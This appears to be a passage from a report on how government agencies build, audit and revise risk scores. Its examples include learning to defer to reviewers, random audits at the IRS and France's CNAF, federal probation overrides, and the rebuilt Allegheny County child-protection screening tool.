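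Learning to defer is a way of deciding which cases the model should leave to a person. The agency estimates how often the model and the reviewers are wrong about each kind of case, and gives no recommendation where the reviewers are likely to do better. Suppose that for claims with old address records, the score is wrong 30 percent of the time and reviewers working alone are wrong 12 percent of the time. For claims with recent records, the score is wrong 6 percent of the time and reviewers 10 percent. The system would leave the claims with old records to reviewers and make recommendations on the rest.

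This requires cases with known answers to test both the model and the reviewers. It also assumes that the recorded outcome is what officials are supposed to predict, and that reviewers will do as well when their workload changes. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested a 2018 version by David Madras and colleagues. On the Allegheny calls, it predicted removals about as well as the method based on agreement but was worse at finding families who needed services, which is unsurprising because Madras and colleagues designed it to predict the recorded outcome.

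An administration could also have its staff decide the cases on which models disagree. Singh and Castillo's 78 prison models, published in 2026, gave conflicting results for roughly 30 percent of people. But Sargeant and colleagues warned the same year that hiding some scores can give people with similar claims different legal protection. Neither study measured whether officials decide such cases better than a model.

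An agency also has to reserve some checks for exploration, which means checking cases that the score would not select in order to learn about them. Suppose Dana's agency gives each of its 1,000 flagged claims a 20 percent chance of a full check and each of the 9,000 others a 2 percent chance. It will typically find about 140 errors among 200 flagged claims and 9 among 180 unflagged ones. Each error found in a flagged claim represents 5 errors, and each one in an unflagged claim represents 50:

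140 × 5 + 9 × 50 = 1,150 errors among 10,000 claims

The estimate of 450 errors among the unflagged claims is rough because it depends on only 9 cases. The true number could be anywhere from about 200 to 850. Weighting also works only if every claim has some chance of being checked. If the agency never checks pensioners, it cannot tell from its data how many of their claims are wrong.

Peter Henderson and colleagues worked with the US tax authority on a design of this kind, which they published in 2022. In tests on past audits, it found about as much unpaid tax as other selection methods and also gave an unbiased estimate of the total.

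### Random audits in American tax and French benefits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores individual tax returns with formulas that estimate whether an audit is likely to change the tax owed. It has long used random audits to update these formulas. Its National Research Program audits a random sample of returns, and the IRS uses the results to revise the formulas and estimate unpaid tax. Examiners can decide not to audit a high-scoring return, but the revision does not depend on those decisions because the sample includes returns with all kinds of scores.

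The random audits also let researchers test other ways of selecting taxpayers. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Much of the gap came from audits of people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers. The IRS mostly selects these claimants with a different system. Using the random audits, the researchers found that selecting taxpayers to recover the most unpaid tax would not have produced this gap. An agency's choice of what to predict can therefore matter as much as the accuracy of its score.

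France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores households to choose which ones to investigate. It has built its model from investigations of several thousand randomly chosen households. The labels therefore do not depend on which households an earlier score selected or on whether staff agreed with that score.

Random selection doesn't settle whether a score is fair. In 2023, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of older versions of CNAF's score and objected that they gave higher scores to people on low incomes. The score predicts overpayments, many of which result from honest mistakes. People with frequently changing incomes have more opportunities to make such mistakes, so an accurate score can still lead to repeated investigations of people who have committed no fraud.

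### How American courts and Allegheny County revised their tools

Officers' overrides helped change the risk score used in federal probation. The original Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) predicted new arrests of any kind. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, officers frequently overrode it for people with persistently violent histories because it did not properly assess their risk of violence. In early 2017 the courts added a separate assessment of that risk, which uses fixed facts about the person and a questionnaire about criminal thinking.

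These overrides may have been less common than "frequently" suggests. In the 2020 study by Cohen and colleagues, policy overrides for violence, mental illness and youth together covered only 0.7 percent of people, although officers also recorded some of these concerns as discretionary overrides. The courts still used the overrides sensibly, as evidence that the tool was missing an outcome. The compendium does not describe using them as training labels. When the compendium appeared in 2018, researchers had not yet validated the new assessment on officers' actual work.

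Allegheny County replaced the first version of its child-protection tool in December 2018. The county attributes the update partly to an independent evaluation (Allegheny County, 2019). In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe dropping the model that predicted repeat reports. Its high scores could reflect custody disputes, and hospital data suggested that it added nothing to the other model. Staff were also less convinced that the calls it scored highly needed an investigation.

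The researchers added the allegations in each report to the model, because staff relied heavily on them and leaving them out might have made the old score less convincing. They removed data on public benefits and most details of mental health and addiction treatment, because the way these were recorded had changed.

Staff opinion therefore influenced the new version, but staff overrides of the old one could not have served as training labels, because the data covered reports from April 2010 to July 2014, before the tool existed. Allegheny County's current web page on the tool, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, does not mention using overrides to update the model.

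Using older data avoids training the new tool on decisions that the old one influenced, but selective labels remain a problem. Of 82,211 records, the researchers could use only the 45,801 in which staff had chosen to investigate. They also acknowledged that tests had overstated the first version's AUC, because siblings could appear in both the training and the test data. A benefit agency can avoid this mistake by putting all claims from one household in either the training data or the test data.

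Vaithianathan and colleagues compared the new score with hospital records to check it against something other than child-protection decisions. The odds of a later visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high for children in the high-risk category as for others. They also looked at cancer, which should be unrelated to the risk of abuse. They found no strong link between cancer and the score, and concluded that the tool was identifying only children at risk of abuse-related injuries.

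Their figures do not fully support this conclusion. Among children who were not Black, the odds of a hospital visit in the high-risk category were 1.68 times as high for cancer (95 percent interval 1.16 to 2.43) and 1.89 times as high for injuries. The cancer estimate is imprecise because cancer is rare in children, but the score may partly reflect how often these children go to hospital for any reason.

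The county changed its rules along with the model. It now recommends screening out reports that score 12 or less if every child is at least 7. In 2019, the score had to be below 11 and every child at least 12. The county says staff suggestions and its own data have influenced its rules. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) could not separate the effect of the rebuilt tool from that of these rules or the pandemic.

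They found that removals from home within 180 days of an investigated report fell by 2.7 percentage points compared with the period before the county had any tool. Removals also fell by 1.5 points after reports for which staff did not use the tool. The tool or the rules might explain the remaining difference of about 1.2 points. An agency could avoid this uncertainty by introducing the new score in some randomly chosen offices first and leaving the rules unchanged until it has the results.

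In 2024 the county planned to tell staff which of their overrides tended to improve decisions and which tended to make them worse. This would use overrides to train staff instead of the model. Some staff had also told researchers that the county discounted their feedback on the tool, and the plan could help with that.

### What the checks cost, and how long the answers take

Audits burden people who have done nothing wrong. If Dana's agency audits 200 flagged claims and 180 unflagged ones, it will audit about 60 honest claimants in the first group and about 171 in the second. The agency can reduce the burden by first checking reliable records it already has. It should keep paying people during an audit, and it should not repeat the mistake of Michigan's unemployment agency, which treated a missing reply as proof of an error. It should also avoid auditing the same person twice in a short time.

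Avoiding random audits can also burden honest taxpayers. In 1995 the IRS cancelled a planned round of detailed random audits after budget cuts and complaints that they were intrusive. Until 2006 it had to keep using formulas built from audits of 1988 tax returns. Because the formulas were outdated, the IRS probably audited some honest taxpayers whom newer ones would have spared. When it resumed random audits, starting with returns for 2001, it cleared some returns using information it already held, without contacting the taxpayer.

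Some outcomes also take years to observe. The Allegheny researchers had to follow each child for two years after a report. When the county introduced the second version, the newest report in its data was more than four years old, and families, services and reporting habits may have changed by then.

An agency can get an earlier warning by tracking outcomes over shorter periods. Researchers have tested the PCRA at 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. If the early figures show that scores are too high or too low, the agency can correct the average with a shift while it waits for enough data to retrain the model. A benefit agency usually has an easier task because an auditor can find out within days whether anyone else lives in Dana's flat.
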